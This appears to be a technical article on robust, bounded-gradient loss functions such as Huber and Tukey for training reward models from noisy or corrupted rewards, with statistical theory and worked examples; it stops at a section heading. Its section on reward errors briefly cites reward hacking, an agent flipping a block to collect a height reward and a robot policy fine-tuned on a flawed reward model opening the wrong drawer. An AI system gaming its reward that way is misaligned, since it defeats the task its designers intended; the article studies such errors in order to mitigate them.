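# Robust loss functions with bounded gradients for learning reward models from noisy rewards

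## Reward models, noisy rewards and the part played by the loss function

A reward model is a learned function, usually a neural network, that scores how good a state, an action or a stretch of behaviour is. Engineers use reward models to train robots and other agents when nobody can write the right reward as a formula, or when the measured reward is too unreliable to use directly. The training data come from sensors and people, so some of the values are wrong, and a few may be wildly wrong. How much harm those few do depends in large part on the loss function, the formula that measures the model's errors during training. Under the usual choice, the squared loss, one bad value can outweigh hundreds of good ones. Robust loss functions limit the influence of any single value. The best known is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

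### Reinforcement learning and the reward model

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes a state *s* (for a robot, mostly the positions and velocities of its joints), takes an action *a* (the torques of its motors) and receives a reward *r*, a single number. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. The goal of training is a policy with a high return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A value function V(s) estimates the expected return from a state under the current policy, and a Q-function Q(s, a) estimates it for a state and a first action. Many algorithms train these estimates towards a target equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. An error in one reward therefore spreads to the estimates for the states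 that lead up to it. A reward model predicts individual rewards rather than the return, a distinction that matters because several experiments test a robust loss only on value functions.

In simulation, researchers usually write the reward by hand. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated walking robot whose reward combines a survival bonus, a term for forward movement and a penalty for control effort. Such formulas are easy to get wrong. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) cites a block-stacking task that rewards the height of a block's bottom face, so an agent can earn the reward by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

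A reward model can learn from four main kinds of signal. The simplest is the numerical reward from the environment. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with squared loss to predict this reward, then used the prediction in place of the raw reward when updating the value function. Another signal is a rating, a number that a person gives to a whole segment of behaviour. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated ratings from 1 to 10. They also used squared loss, training the model so that its predicted rewards over a segment of at most 50 steps added up to the rating.

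With pairwise preferences, a person watches two segments and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the segments' summed rewards into a probability, and the model learns by applying a cross-entropy loss to that probability. Demonstrations contain no scores. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal, but many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, as Yu and colleagues point out. Metz and colleagues took a simpler approach and treated each demonstration as preferred to random behaviour. The Huber loss can directly replace the squared loss for numerical rewards and ratings, but preferences and demonstrations need a different method to make learning robust.

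The newest reward models for robots take camera images and a written instruction as input. *Robometer* (2026), for example, predicts how far a task has progressed, and its output falls sharply when a robot drops or spills something.

### How the loss turns an error into a push

The residual, *e*, is the observed reward minus the model's prediction, and the squared loss is ½e². Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly making small changes to every parameter of the network, using small random batches of data. For one data point, the change in a parameter is the product of the step size, the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, and the sensitivity of the prediction to that parameter. The choice of loss determines the second factor, which is *e* for the squared loss.

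Under the squared loss ½e², the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction is as large as the residual e, so a residual of 100 produces a gradient 1,000 times larger than a residual of 0.1. If the network is equally sensitive at every point, it takes 1,000 ordinary points, all with gradients in the opposite direction, to cancel one outlier. The absolute loss |e| gives both residuals a gradient of size 1. A Huber loss that turns linear at a residual of 1 gives them gradients of size 1 and 0.1, a ratio of ten. The absolute and Huber losses both have a bounded gradient, meaning that its size never exceeds a fixed value.

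The gradients also determine the prediction at which training settles. If the model is flexible enough to treat each situation separately, the gradients of the squared loss cancel at the mean of the rewards observed there. The gradients of the absolute loss cancel at the median, where as many rewards lie above the prediction as below it. The mean and median are equal when the noise is symmetric but differ when it is skewed, in which case the choice of loss also determines which of them the model learns.

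### Kinds of reward noise

Romoff and colleagues call a reward corrupted when a noise process makes it differ from the true reward. The right remedy depends on the noise process.

Small symmetric noise is the mildest case. For example, a robot's speed sensor may read slightly high at one moment and slightly low at the next. Romoff and colleagues simulated this by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.4. Such errors cancel out on average, and the mean of N independent readings has 1/N the variance of a single reading. The squared loss works well here, and a robust loss offers little improvement.

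Rare gross errors are a different problem, and losses with bounded gradients are designed to handle it. The standard HalfCheetah task rewards a simulated robot for forward speed, which is the distance covered divided by a time step of 0.05 seconds. If a position tracker on such a robot misplaced it by one metre for a single step, the reward would jump by 20 and then fall by 20 on the next step. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies a harsher case in a small taxi game, where a correct drop-off earns +20 and an adversary occasionally replaces that reward with an extreme negative value. If that value were −1,000, corrupting one drop-off in fifty would bring the average below zero, and a reward model trained by squared loss would predict a negative reward for correct drop-offs.

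Heavy-tailed rewards look like corrupted rewards in the data, but their extreme values are correct. The simulated Humanoid receives a penalty proportional to the square of the contact forces on its body, so one hard landing can add a far larger penalty than many ordinary steps. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* documentation lists a default cap of 10 on this term. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) assumes only that the clean rewards have a finite second moment, and it also lets an adversary corrupt some of them. The learner receives only the reward values, and an extreme one may come from either the adversary or the tail of the clean distribution. A loss that limits the influence of extreme corrupted rewards also limits the influence of extreme correct ones, which is a real drawback when the designer cares about rare large rewards.

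Skewed errors fall mainly on one side of the true reward. Romoff and colleagues randomly blanked out rewards, as happens when a human trainer forgets to reward the robot. In a separate test they replaced up to 40% of rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1. At the 40% rate, the mean of the observed rewards shrinks to 0.6 times the true reward. If the true reward is fixed for each situation, the median does not change, because more than half of the observations are still correct. An absolute loss could therefore recover the true reward in principle, but it would fail if more than half of the rewards were corrupted and the errors all lay on the same side.

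A systematic error recurs whenever the robot repeats the same behavior. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, name several sources of reward noise that can produce a bias, including instructors who judge by different standards and adversaries who reverse a sensor's reading. Opryshko and colleagues built two robot examples of systematic error. In one, a simulated Ant receives a false bonus when high contact force coincides with forward speed, which represents a saturated motion sensor. In the other, HalfCheetah receives a false bonus when it runs fast with its front end close to the ground, as if an optical speed sensor had failed.

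Current reward models show errors of this sort too. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked a robot to open the middle drawer and found that *Robometer* scored an attempt that opened the upper drawer as highly as a correct one. They then fine-tuned a policy on those scores in simulation and ran it on a real Franka arm. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3% before fine-tuning, compared with 10.0% when the policy was fine-tuned on the simulator's own task-completion signal. Capping the gradient offers little protection against such errors, because no single observation stands out from the rest.

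A preference label is flipped when, for example, a person comparing two clips of a robot arm reaching for a cup clicks on the worse one. Metz and colleagues report that Christiano and colleagues (2017), whose work most later preference learning builds on, simulated human error by flipping 10% of labels at random. Metz and colleagues instead perturb the underlying rewards, so that mistakes fall mainly on pairs of nearly equal quality, which is probably closer to how people err. *MAVRL* (2026) gets a similar pattern by drawing each label from the Bradley–Terry probability. Unlike a wrong reward of −1,000, a flipped label has no magnitude, so a threshold on reward residuals can't be applied to it.

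### The simulated tasks

Most of the experiments use continuous control tasks, whose actions are real numbers such as joint torques. Six of the tasks run in the physics simulator MuJoCo and come with Gymnasium, a software library that the Farama Foundation maintains. The sizes below are for the older versions (v4 for most tasks) and come from *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026).

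| Task | Robot and goal | Numbers in the state | Numbers in the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one-legged robot, hops forward | 11 | 3 |
| HalfCheetah | flat two-legged runner | 17 | 6 |
| Walker2d | flat biped, walks forward | 17 | 6 |
| Reacher | jointed arm, reaches a target | 11 | 2 |
| Ant | four-legged robot, runs | 27 | 8 |
| Humanoid | two-legged, two-armed robot, walks | 376 | 17 |

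The current Humanoid has 348 numbers in its state, because the maintainers dropped entries that were always zero.

Two other collections, the *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) and Meta-World, also appear often. The Control Suite covers similar robots, but *dm_control* (2020) states that all its rewards lie between 0 and 1, except in one domain. If the predictions stay in that range too, no clean residual can exceed 1, so a Huber loss with its threshold at 1 is identical to the squared loss until some corruption pushes a reward out of range. Meta-World consists of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm, such as opening a drawer or picking up an object. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pick-and-place reward peaked at around 1,200 per step in the first version and at 10 in the second. A residual of 10 is therefore below 1% of the success reward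 in the first version but the entire range in the second, so a threshold that suits the first may have no effect in the second.

These tasks are convenient but fairly crude stand-ins for robots. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* reports that the robot models date from around 2012, are not realistic, and no longer challenge the best algorithms.

### What each kind of evidence can show

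Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with suitably corrected rewards converges to the optimal Q-function, assuming a finite set of states and known rates at which the noise turns one reward level into another. The proof does not cover a neural network controlling continuous joint angles, though it may still explain why a method works in that setting.

Tests with planted noise start from a clean simulated reward, corrupt it in a known way and measure how well the agent does on the clean one. The researcher knows exactly which values are wrong, which is almost never possible with real data. The main weakness of these tests is the choice of noise. Metz and colleagues concede that their additive Gaussian errors are a simple assumption and call for noise fitted to measurements of people. Results also vary by chance. Tanaka and Mahmood ran identically configured agents 100 times per task,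 and on one Control Suite task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs of a standard algorithm failed outright. Five to ten runs are common in this literature, and at that failure rate a researcher who ran five agents would see no failures about one time in six.

An ablation, which changes one component and holds the rest fixed, gives the most direct evidence about a loss function. If a paper adopts the Huber loss along with four other changes, its gains cannot be attributed to the loss. The reward scale must also stay fixed. When McLean and colleagues trained PaCo, a method for learning several tasks at once, on the same ten Meta-World tasks, its success rate was 26.2% with the first version of the rewards and 73.6% with the second, a gap large enough to obscure most differences between losses.

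In studies with real feedback, the errors are whatever mixture people and sensors produce. There is usually no true reward to compare with, so researchers judge the reward model by the behaviour it produces, which is an imperfect measure. Metz and colleagues found only a weak relation between how closely a learned reward tracked the true one and how well the resulting agent performed. On Humanoid, some agents came near expert level with rewards that correlated poorly with the true reward. Success rates alone can also mislead. In the simulated drawer task of Luo and colleagues, training on *Robometer* raised correct openings by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9.

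## Statistical theory: the Huber loss and the pull of a single outlier

The statistician Peter Huber introduced the Huber loss in 1964 to estimate the centre of a set of measurements when a few of them are grossly wrong. His theory concerns one unknown number, so it fits a reward model quite well if the model learns a separate prediction for each state. It fits less well when the model has to generalise across states, because an unusual input can then distort the model as much as an unusual reward can.

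### The definition and its gradient

For a residual e and a threshold δ, the Huber loss is

- ½e² if |e| ≤ δ
- δ|e| − ½δ² if |e| > δ

Subtracting ½δ² makes the two pieces meet at |e| = δ. The derivative of the loss with respect to the residual e is e clipped to the range [−δ, δ], or max(−δ, min(e, δ)). The derivative with respect to the prediction has the same size and the opposite sign. Moving the prediction by one unit therefore changes the loss by at most δ, so the loss has a Lipschitz constant of δ.

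The two pieces have the same slope at the threshold, so the gradient has no jump. Saleh and Saleh (2022) point out in *Statistical Properties of the log-cosh Loss Function Used in Machine Learning* that the second derivative jumps there from 1 to 0. This matters for optimisers that use curvature, such as Newton's method, but hardly at all for ordinary gradient descent.

The Huber loss is convex because its gradient never falls as the residual rises. For linear regression with enough data, *Robustness and Tractability for Non-convex M-estimators* (2019) finds that the Huber loss has a single stationary point whether or not the data contain outliers, so gradient descent can converge only to that point. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, whose predictions are not a convex function of their weights. Noel, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Alternate loss functions and regression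 models that achieve robustness to outliers* that a convex loss at least adds no local minima of its own.

As δ goes to infinity, every residual falls inside the threshold and the Huber loss becomes the squared loss. As δ goes to 0, the loss also goes to 0, but the loss divided by δ approaches the absolute loss. Lowering δ shrinks the gradients of all residuals beyond it, so with plain gradient descent, changing the threshold acts partly like changing the learning rate.

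### Ten rewards at one state

Suppose a robot takes the same action in the same state ten times, and its sensors report rewards of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 11. The model outputs a single prediction, θ, for all ten. Minimizing squared loss gives the mean, 2.0, which is far from all ten readings. Minimizing absolute loss gives the median, 1.0.

The Huber estimate is the θ at which the clipped residuals add up to zero. With δ = 0.5, the reward of 11 contributes 0.5 to this sum. If the other nine rewards lie within 0.5 of θ, their residuals are not clipped and add up to 9 − 9θ, because the nine rewards sum to 9. Solving 9 − 9θ + 0.5 = 0 gives θ ≈ 1.056, and all nine rewards lie within 0.5 of that value, as assumed.

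If the 11 becomes 1001, the mean rises to 101, but the Huber estimate stays at 1.056 because the outlier still contributes 0.5 to the equation.

*Robust Linear Regression* (Yu, Yao and Bai, 2014) describes a proof that Huber's estimator is equivalent to a form of least squares in which each observation may receive its own correction, with a penalty proportional to the correction's size. In the example, the correction turns the 11 into 1.556, which is δ above the prediction, and the plain mean of the ten corrected rewards is 1.056. The Huber loss thus keeps the direction of the outlier's deviation but discards most of its size. If the 11 was a real reward, this correction is a mistake, and the uncorrected mean of 2.0 is the better estimate of the expected reward.

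For any threshold δ between 0.225 and 9, the Huber estimate in this example is 1 + δ/9, so a threshold of 5 gives 1.56. At 9, the outlier falls inside the threshold and the estimate equals the mean. A threshold that is too large therefore removes the protection against moderate outliers, though it still limits the effect of an outlier at 1001.

Saleh and Saleh give a similar example with 25 numbers, 24 of them between −2.8 and 3.07 and one at 20.5. The mean is 0.73. Minimizing the log-cosh loss, which is similar to the Huber loss but smoother, gives an estimate of −0.06, close to the mean of the other 24 numbers, −0.09. The standard error of this estimate is 0.28, a third of the mean's 0.84.

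### The contamination model and the minimax theorem

In Huber's contamination model, each error comes from a unit-variance Gaussian distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an unknown distribution H with probability ε. The goal is to find the estimator that performs best under the worst-case H.

Huber looked for the answer among M-estimators. An M-estimator is the value that minimises the sum of some loss over all residuals. The mean, the median and the Huber estimate are all examples. In the lectures *Robust statistics*, Loh (2023) shows that with n readings and symmetric noise, the variance of an M-estimate is approximately E[ψ(e)²] / (n · E[ψ′(e)]²), where ψ(e) is the gradient of the loss at residual e and E is the average over the noise.

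For the squared loss, ψ(e) = e, and n times the variance is 1 − ε plus ε times the mean square of the contaminating errors. If 10% of the rewards have errors with a standard deviation of 10, this equals 0.9 + 10 = 10.9, compared with 1 for clean data, and larger errors raise it without limit. Under the Huber loss, an error adds at most δ² to the average in the numerator, however large it is. With 10% contamination and δ = 1.14, Loh's formula gives at most 1.49 for every symmetric H.

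The minimax theorem states that no other M-estimator has a smaller worst-case variance than the Huber estimator, provided δ suits the contamination rate. According to *Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models* (2016), the result holds among all translation-invariant estimators, which rise by *a* when every reading rises by *a*. The proof derives the worst noise distribution, which is Gaussian in the middle and has exponential tails. The Huber loss is the negative logarithm of this distribution's density, up to a constant, so minimising it is maximum-likelihood estimation under the worst-case noise.

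The theorem's main restriction is that H must be symmetric, producing errors above and below the truth equally often. Corrupted rewards often violate this assumption, as they do in the taxi game. One-sided errors cause a bias that more data does not remove. A thousand copies of the ten rewards above would still give 1.056. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, prove that under a natural form of one-sided contamination, neither the median nor the Huber estimator converges to the true value.

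The bias is small even when 10% of the errors are huge and all on one side. In that case, Loh's formula gives a bias of 0.14 standard deviations of the clean noise for the median, and about 0.18 for a Huber estimator with δ at 1.345 standard deviations. No translation-invariant estimator has a smaller worst-case bias than the median. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) later extended the minimax approach to asymmetric contamination by minimising functions of both the variance and the bias. *Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models* shows that if the noise is skewed but has a finite variance, a threshold that grows with the sample size can remove the bias in the limit.

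The theorem also assumes that the statistician knows ε and the scale of the clean noise, and it applies to very large samples with a single unknown parameter. *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) studies regressions in which the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of data points, where the bound on the variance can fail. Even that setting does not cover the many neural networks that have more parameters than data points.

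### Influence, efficiency and breakdown

The influence function measures the effect on an estimate of adding a tiny share of data at a given value. Let T(F) be the estimate for data with distribution F, and replace a share t of the data with readings at x. The influence function is the resulting change in T, divided by t, as t goes to zero. For an M-estimator, Loh derives the formula

influence at x = ψ(x − T) / E[ψ′(e)].

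The numerator of the influence function is the gradient of the loss, so a bounded gradient gives a bounded influence function. For the mean, the influence of a point x is x minus the mean, which is unbounded.

We can check the formula on the ten rewards. The nine good ones all lie inside the threshold, where ψ′ = 1, so a distant outlier has an influence of 0.5. The outlier makes up a tenth of the data, so the formula predicts a shift of 0.05, and the actual shift is 0.056.

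Robustness has a cost when the noise is purely Gaussian, because clipping then discards useful information. Efficiency measures this cost as the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the robust estimate. *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models* (2026) gives the variance of the Huber estimate under Gaussian noise for any threshold. With φ and Φ for the standard Gaussian density and distribution function, and c for the threshold in standard deviations, it is

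G(c) = [1 − 2cφ(c) + 2(c² − 1)Φ(−c)] / [1 − 2Φ(−c)]²,

and the efficiency is 1/G(c). The table below combines this formula with Loh's for the maximum influence and for the contamination rate at which each threshold is the minimax choice.

| Threshold (standard deviations of clean noise) | Efficiency | Maximum influence | Contamination rate it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 64% | 1.25 | approaches 100% |
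| 0.5 | 79% | 1.31 | 44% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 1.46 | 14% |
| 1.345 | 95% | 1.64 | 6% |
| 2.0 | 99% | 2.10 | 0.8% |
| infinite (mean) | 100% | unlimited | 0% |

The standard threshold is 1.345. With it, the Huber estimator needs about 105 clean readings to be as precise as the ordinary average of 100, whereas the median needs 157. Loh also presents a theorem by Frank Hampel, who developed the influence function. It states that, for Gaussian data, no M-estimator with the same limit on its influence has a lower variance than the Huber estimator.

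Klooster and Nielsen object to how statisticians choose the constant, because the figure of 95% describes data without contamination, and anyone who adopts a robust loss presumably expects some. The last column of the table shows that a designer who expects a fifth of the rewards to be wrong should set the threshold below one standard deviation.

The influence function describes how an estimator responds to small amounts of contamination. For larger amounts, the breakdown point gives the smallest share of bad data that can drive the estimate arbitrarily far away. A single bad reading can do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which goes to zero as the sample grows. The median and the Huber estimator have a breakdown point of one half when the task is to estimate a single number with a fixed scale.

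Suppose six of ten rewards are correct at 1.0 and four are corrupted to 1001. With δ = 0.5, the Huber estimate is about 1.33, which is noticeably wrong but still usable. With five of each, the gradients cancel at every prediction between 1.5 and 1000.5, so all of those predictions have the same loss. If six of the ten are corrupted, the estimate is about 1000.67. The breakdown point is the fraction of corrupted data at which an estimate becomes worthless, but an estimate can be badly biased well below that fraction.

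### Why the threshold needs an estimate of scale

Setting the threshold at 1.345 standard deviations requires an estimate of the standard deviation of the clean noise, and outliers distort that estimate too. In the example of ten rewards, the outlier at 1001 raises the ordinary standard deviation to 316, which gives a threshold of 425. The loss still clips the outlier at this threshold, but the Huber estimate becomes 48.

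A common solution is to use the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the readings from their median. In the example, the MAD is 0.1. Multiplying it by 1.483 makes it match the standard deviation for Gaussian data, which leads to a threshold of 0.2 and a Huber estimate of 1.025, wherever the outlier lies. Another option is the interquartile range, the distance between the first and third quartiles, but it breaks down when a quarter of the data are bad, whereas the MAD withstands up to half. Klooster and Nielsen show that neither converges to the correct scale under contamination and that both are typically too large. This makes the threshold somewhat too high, a much smaller error than a threshold of 425.

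Huber also proposed fitting the prediction and the scale σ together. Loh gives the objective as the sum over all data of (ρ(e/σ) + a) · σ, where ρ is the loss and *a* is a constant that makes the estimates consistent. This objective is convex in both unknowns if ρ is convex. The negative log-likelihood, a simpler objective, is generally not convex in both.

Choosing δ is harder for a reward model because the noise may be small in one state and large in another. A single δ then clips ordinary noise in the noisier state and leaves moderate outliers unclipped in the other. The noise scale also depends on the units of the reward, which differ greatly even between the two versions of Meta-World.

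The residuals also change during training. If a new model predicts 0 for the ten rewards above, all ten residuals exceed 0.5, and the good rewards receive the same gradient as the bad one. Training still succeeds because all ten gradients push the prediction upwards until it nears 1, where the good rewards begin to counteract the bad one's pull. A threshold calculated from these early residuals would reflect the untrained model's error more than the noise in the rewards.

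### Bounded and redescending gradients

The Huber loss limits an outlier's gradient but never reduces it to zero. The gradient of a redescending loss rises for small residuals and then falls back towards zero as they grow, so gross outliers have little effect on the model. The table compares gradients with respect to the residual. The scale *c* is 1 except for Tukey's loss, where it is the usual 4.685.

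| Loss | Gradient at residual e | At e = 1 | At e = 10 | Convex? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | e | 1 | 10 | yes |
| Absolute | sign of e | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Huber, δ = 1 | e clipped at ±1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Log-cosh | tanh(e) | 0.76 | 1.00 | yes |
| Pseudo-Huber | e / √(1 + e²) | 0.71 | 1.00 | yes |
| Cauchy | 2e / (e² + 2) | 0.67 | 0.20 | no |
| Tukey | e(1 − (e/c)²)² up to c, then 0 | 0.91 | 0 | no |
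| Barron's, shape α < 2 | e(1 + e²/(2 − α))^(α/2 − 1) | 0.64 for α = −2 | 0.015 for α = −2 | only if α ≥ 1 |

Log-cosh and pseudo-Huber are smooth losses that behave much like the Huber loss. In its usual form, log-cosh has no threshold to set, so the units of the reward determine where it changes from roughly quadratic to roughly linear.

The loss in Barron (2017), *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function*, includes several of the others as special cases. It equals the squared loss when its shape parameter α is 2, pseudo-Huber when α is 1 and Cauchy when α is 0. As α goes to minus infinity, it becomes the Welsch loss, which almost completely ignores residuals larger than three times the scale parameter c. *A Power Transform* (2025) arranges the same losses along a different single parameter.

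The gradient of Barron's loss is bounded only for α of 1 or less. At α = 1.5 it grows roughly with the square root of the residual, so a loss called "robust" can still have an unbounded gradient. This matters because the adaptive version learns α during training. Minimising the loss itself over α would fail, because lowering α always reduces the loss on outliers. Barron instead minimises the negative log-likelihood of a matching probability distribution, which penalises small errors more as α falls.

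Barron tested this on image models, not rewards. On raw pixels, the adaptive loss reached a validation score of 10,240, compared with 9,602 for a fixed Cauchy distribution and 8,662 for a Gaussian (higher is better). On a frequency transform of the same images, the fixed Cauchy did worse than the Gaussian, so choosing strong robustness in advance can evidently hurt. The adaptive loss's distribution exists only for α ≥ 0, so the adaptive version can't learn to ignore outliers as thoroughly as Tukey's loss does.

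Redescending losses can avoid the bias that one-sided errors cause. For the ten rewards, Tukey's loss with a scale from the MAD gives exactly 1.0 because the outlier's gradient is zero. This requires training to start close enough to that value. Klooster and Nielsen prove that the Tukey estimator converges to the true value even under one-sided contamination, if the outliers are clearly separated from the good data and not too numerous. With Gaussian noise and the correct scale, their condition allows up to about 47% outliers. If the estimated scale is too small, the allowed fraction is lower because some good data also get zero gradient.

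Tukey's loss has the drawback of being non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts. With the MAD's scale of 0.148, Tukey's gradient is zero for every residual above 0.69. A new model that predicts 0 has residuals of at least 0.8 on all ten rewards, so it receives no gradient and never learns. A model that starts near 11 would settle on the outlier. Minimizing the Huber loss gives 1.056 from either starting point.

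Two methods can reduce this risk. Barron suggests starting with a convex loss and gradually lowering α, which is called graduated non-convexity. Statisticians often use the MM-estimator, which starts from a highly robust but inefficient fit, estimates the scale from its residuals and then minimises a redescending loss from there. Both methods need an early fit good enough to separate outliers from data the model has not yet learned. This is hard in reward learning, because a rare success can be indistinguishable from an outlier for a model trained only on failures.

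### Extreme inputs

The guarantees so far concern unusual rewards. Bounding the loss's gradient with respect to the residual does not limit the effect of an extreme input to the reward model. Statisticians say that a data point with an extreme input has high leverage, because it can change the whole fit.

Linear regression shows why. The prediction is the sum of each input times its weight, and the gradient for one weight is the clipped residual multiplied by that weight's input, so the gradient has no limit if the inputs have none. In *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that the average gradient of the Huber loss for a weight can be as large as the threshold times the average size of its input.

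Suppose a reward model predicts wx, where x is a contact-force reading and w is the model's only weight. Nine observations have x = 1 and a reward of 1, which w = 1 fits perfectly. In the tenth, the force sensor glitches and reports x = 100, with a reward of 0. At w = 1, the tenth residual is −100. The Huber loss with δ = 0.5 clips it to −0.5, but multiplying by the input gives a pull of −50 on the weight. The nine good observations together can pull back with at most 4.5. Training therefore ends at w = 0.00045, and the model predicts almost no reward anywhere. The squared loss gives w = 0.0009, which is also useless. The Huber loss does slightly worse because it also clips the residuals of the good observations.

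This is why the breakdown point of one half does not carry over. Yu, Yao and Bai report that in regression with unrestricted inputs, the absolute loss, the Huber loss and every other M-estimator whose gradient never decreases have a breakdown point of 1/n, the same as least squares. Consistent with this, the influence function Loh gives for regression is bounded in the response but grows without limit in the input.

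The Huber loss handles outliers well when they are vertical, meaning that they have ordinary inputs but extreme responses. Saleh and Saleh fitted a line to the yearly number of telephone calls in Belgium from 1950 to 1973, where six of the 24 values come from a different way of counting. Least squares gives a slope of 0.504, while the Huber loss gives 0.143, close to the 0.146 from a rank-based method.

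In a harder test, Noel and colleagues mixed 1,000 points scattered around a line with 500 outliers in a tight cluster well below it. Squared loss missed the true slope by 53.4% and the Huber loss by 23.3%. The best loss they tried, the residual times its hyperbolic tangent, missed by 5.3%. Its gradient is bounded too, so we can tell little about the size of the remaining error from a bounded gradient alone. The test combines a high contamination rate, errors on one side and inputs concentrated in one place, so it can't show how much each contributed.

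Bounding the loss as well as its gradient can help. *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators* (2015) concludes that, among the estimators it studies, only those with a bounded loss, such as Tukey's, resist high-leverage points. In the force-sensor example, Tukey's loss with a cut-off of 2 ignores the tenth observation if training starts at w = 1, but if training starts at w = 0, w settles near zero, as it does with the other losses. The starting point also mattered for the ten rewards.

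A more direct remedy is to limit the inputs. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) combines Huber regression with a filter for extreme inputs. Clipping the inputs is a cruder version of the same idea. In the example, clipping x at 10 raises the final weight only to 0.045, but clipping it at 3 raises it to 0.83. Another option is to down-weight extreme inputs, which statisticians call generalised M-estimation. Yu, Yao and Bai note that this also down-weights good leverage points, which are extreme inputs that fit the pattern in the rest of the data. For example, if a slipping position tracker adds 20 to both the measured speed and the speed reward, the point still lies on the correct line and does no harm. The standard versions also have a breakdown point of at most 1/(p + 1) for p parameters, which is practically zero for a neural network.

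Zhou and colleagues make the gradient robust instead of the loss. They divide the data into blocks, average the gradient within each block and take the median of the block averages separately for every parameter. An extreme input then distorts only the average of its own block. They compared this method with an adaptive Huber regression on simulated data with 800 inputs and heavy tails in both the inputs and the noise. The Huber method had a narrower spread of errors than the non-robust methods, and the block method had consistently low errors at most sample sizes. Their proofs cover sparse linear and logistic regression with heavy-tailed data, and they leave adversarial corruption to future work.

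## Theory for neural networks: what a bounded gradient does and does not limit

Even under the Huber loss, one extreme input can distort a whole linear regression, and neural networks share this weakness. A large network can also fit every reward in its training data, including the wrong ones, and a bounded gradient only delays this.

### The gradient for one observation

Let r̂(x) be the reward that a network with parameters θ predicts for input x, and let ψ(e) be the gradient of the loss at residual e. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is −ψ(e) · ∇r̂(x), where ∇r̂(x) lists the derivatives of the prediction with respect to every parameter. The Huber loss keeps |ψ(e)| at or below δ, so

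‖gradient for one observation‖ ≤ δ · ‖∇r̂(x)‖.

The squared loss has |e| in place of δ, and therefore no fixed limit.

The loss does not limit ‖∇r̂(x)‖. Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, writes out the derivatives layer by layer. The gradient for a first-layer weight contains that weight's input as a factor, so an extreme reading from a glitching sensor can inflate it, just as in linear regression. The hidden units sometimes prevent this. A ReLU unit outputs zero and passes no gradient when an extreme input pushes its weighted sum below zero. In Werner's simulations, extreme inputs generally did little harm on small data sets when the hidden units had a logistic activation, which levels off at both ends. They did far more harm with softplus units, whose output can grow without limit.

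### Three Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant is the most a function's output can change per unit change of its input. Papers on robust reward learning use the term for three different functions, and bounding the constant of one does not necessarily bound the others.

The Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the prediction is δ for the Huber loss, 1 for the absolute loss and infinite for the squared loss.

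The Lipschitz constant of the training objective, as a function of the parameters, is at most δ times the largest possible ‖∇r̂(x)‖. In most networks this maximum is infinite, because the derivative with respect to a weight in one layer grows with the weights in the others. For example, in the network r̂ = w₂w₁x, the derivative with respect to w₁ is w₂x, which grows with w₂. A guarantee therefore also needs some control over the weights. *Risk Bounds for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) combines a Lipschitz loss with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and proves error bounds for deep regression that hold even if an adversary plants outliers. The bounds apply to networks that exactly or nearly minimise the penalised objective, but not to worse local minima, where gradient descent may well end up.

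The Lipschitz constant of the reward model with respect to its input measures how sharply the predicted reward can change between neighbouring states. The threshold δ does not limit this constant. If a network fits a reward of 1,001 at one state and a reward of 1 at another state 0.01 away, the constant is at least 100,000, whichever loss was used in training. Spectral normalisation limits it directly by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that no linear layer can increase the distance between two inputs.

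In *Noise-Guided Transport* (Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis, 2026), the loss helps determine how smooth the learned reward is. The method learns a reward from demonstrations with two networks. One, f†, has fixed random weights. The other, f, is trained to match f† on the expert's data and to differ from it on the agent's. If ℓ is the loss that compares their outputs and h(x) = ℓ(f(x), f†(x)), the reward is exp(−h(x)). Blondé et al. prove that h has a Lipschitz constant of at most Λ(ℓ) · (Λ(f) + Λ(f†)), where Λ denotes the Lipschitz constant of each part. A Huber loss, which has a bounded gradient, therefore helps keep this reward smooth, as does spectral normalisation of both networks. An ordinary reward model outputs the reward itself, so the loss plays no part after training and gives no such guarantee.

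### One outlier in a batch of 256

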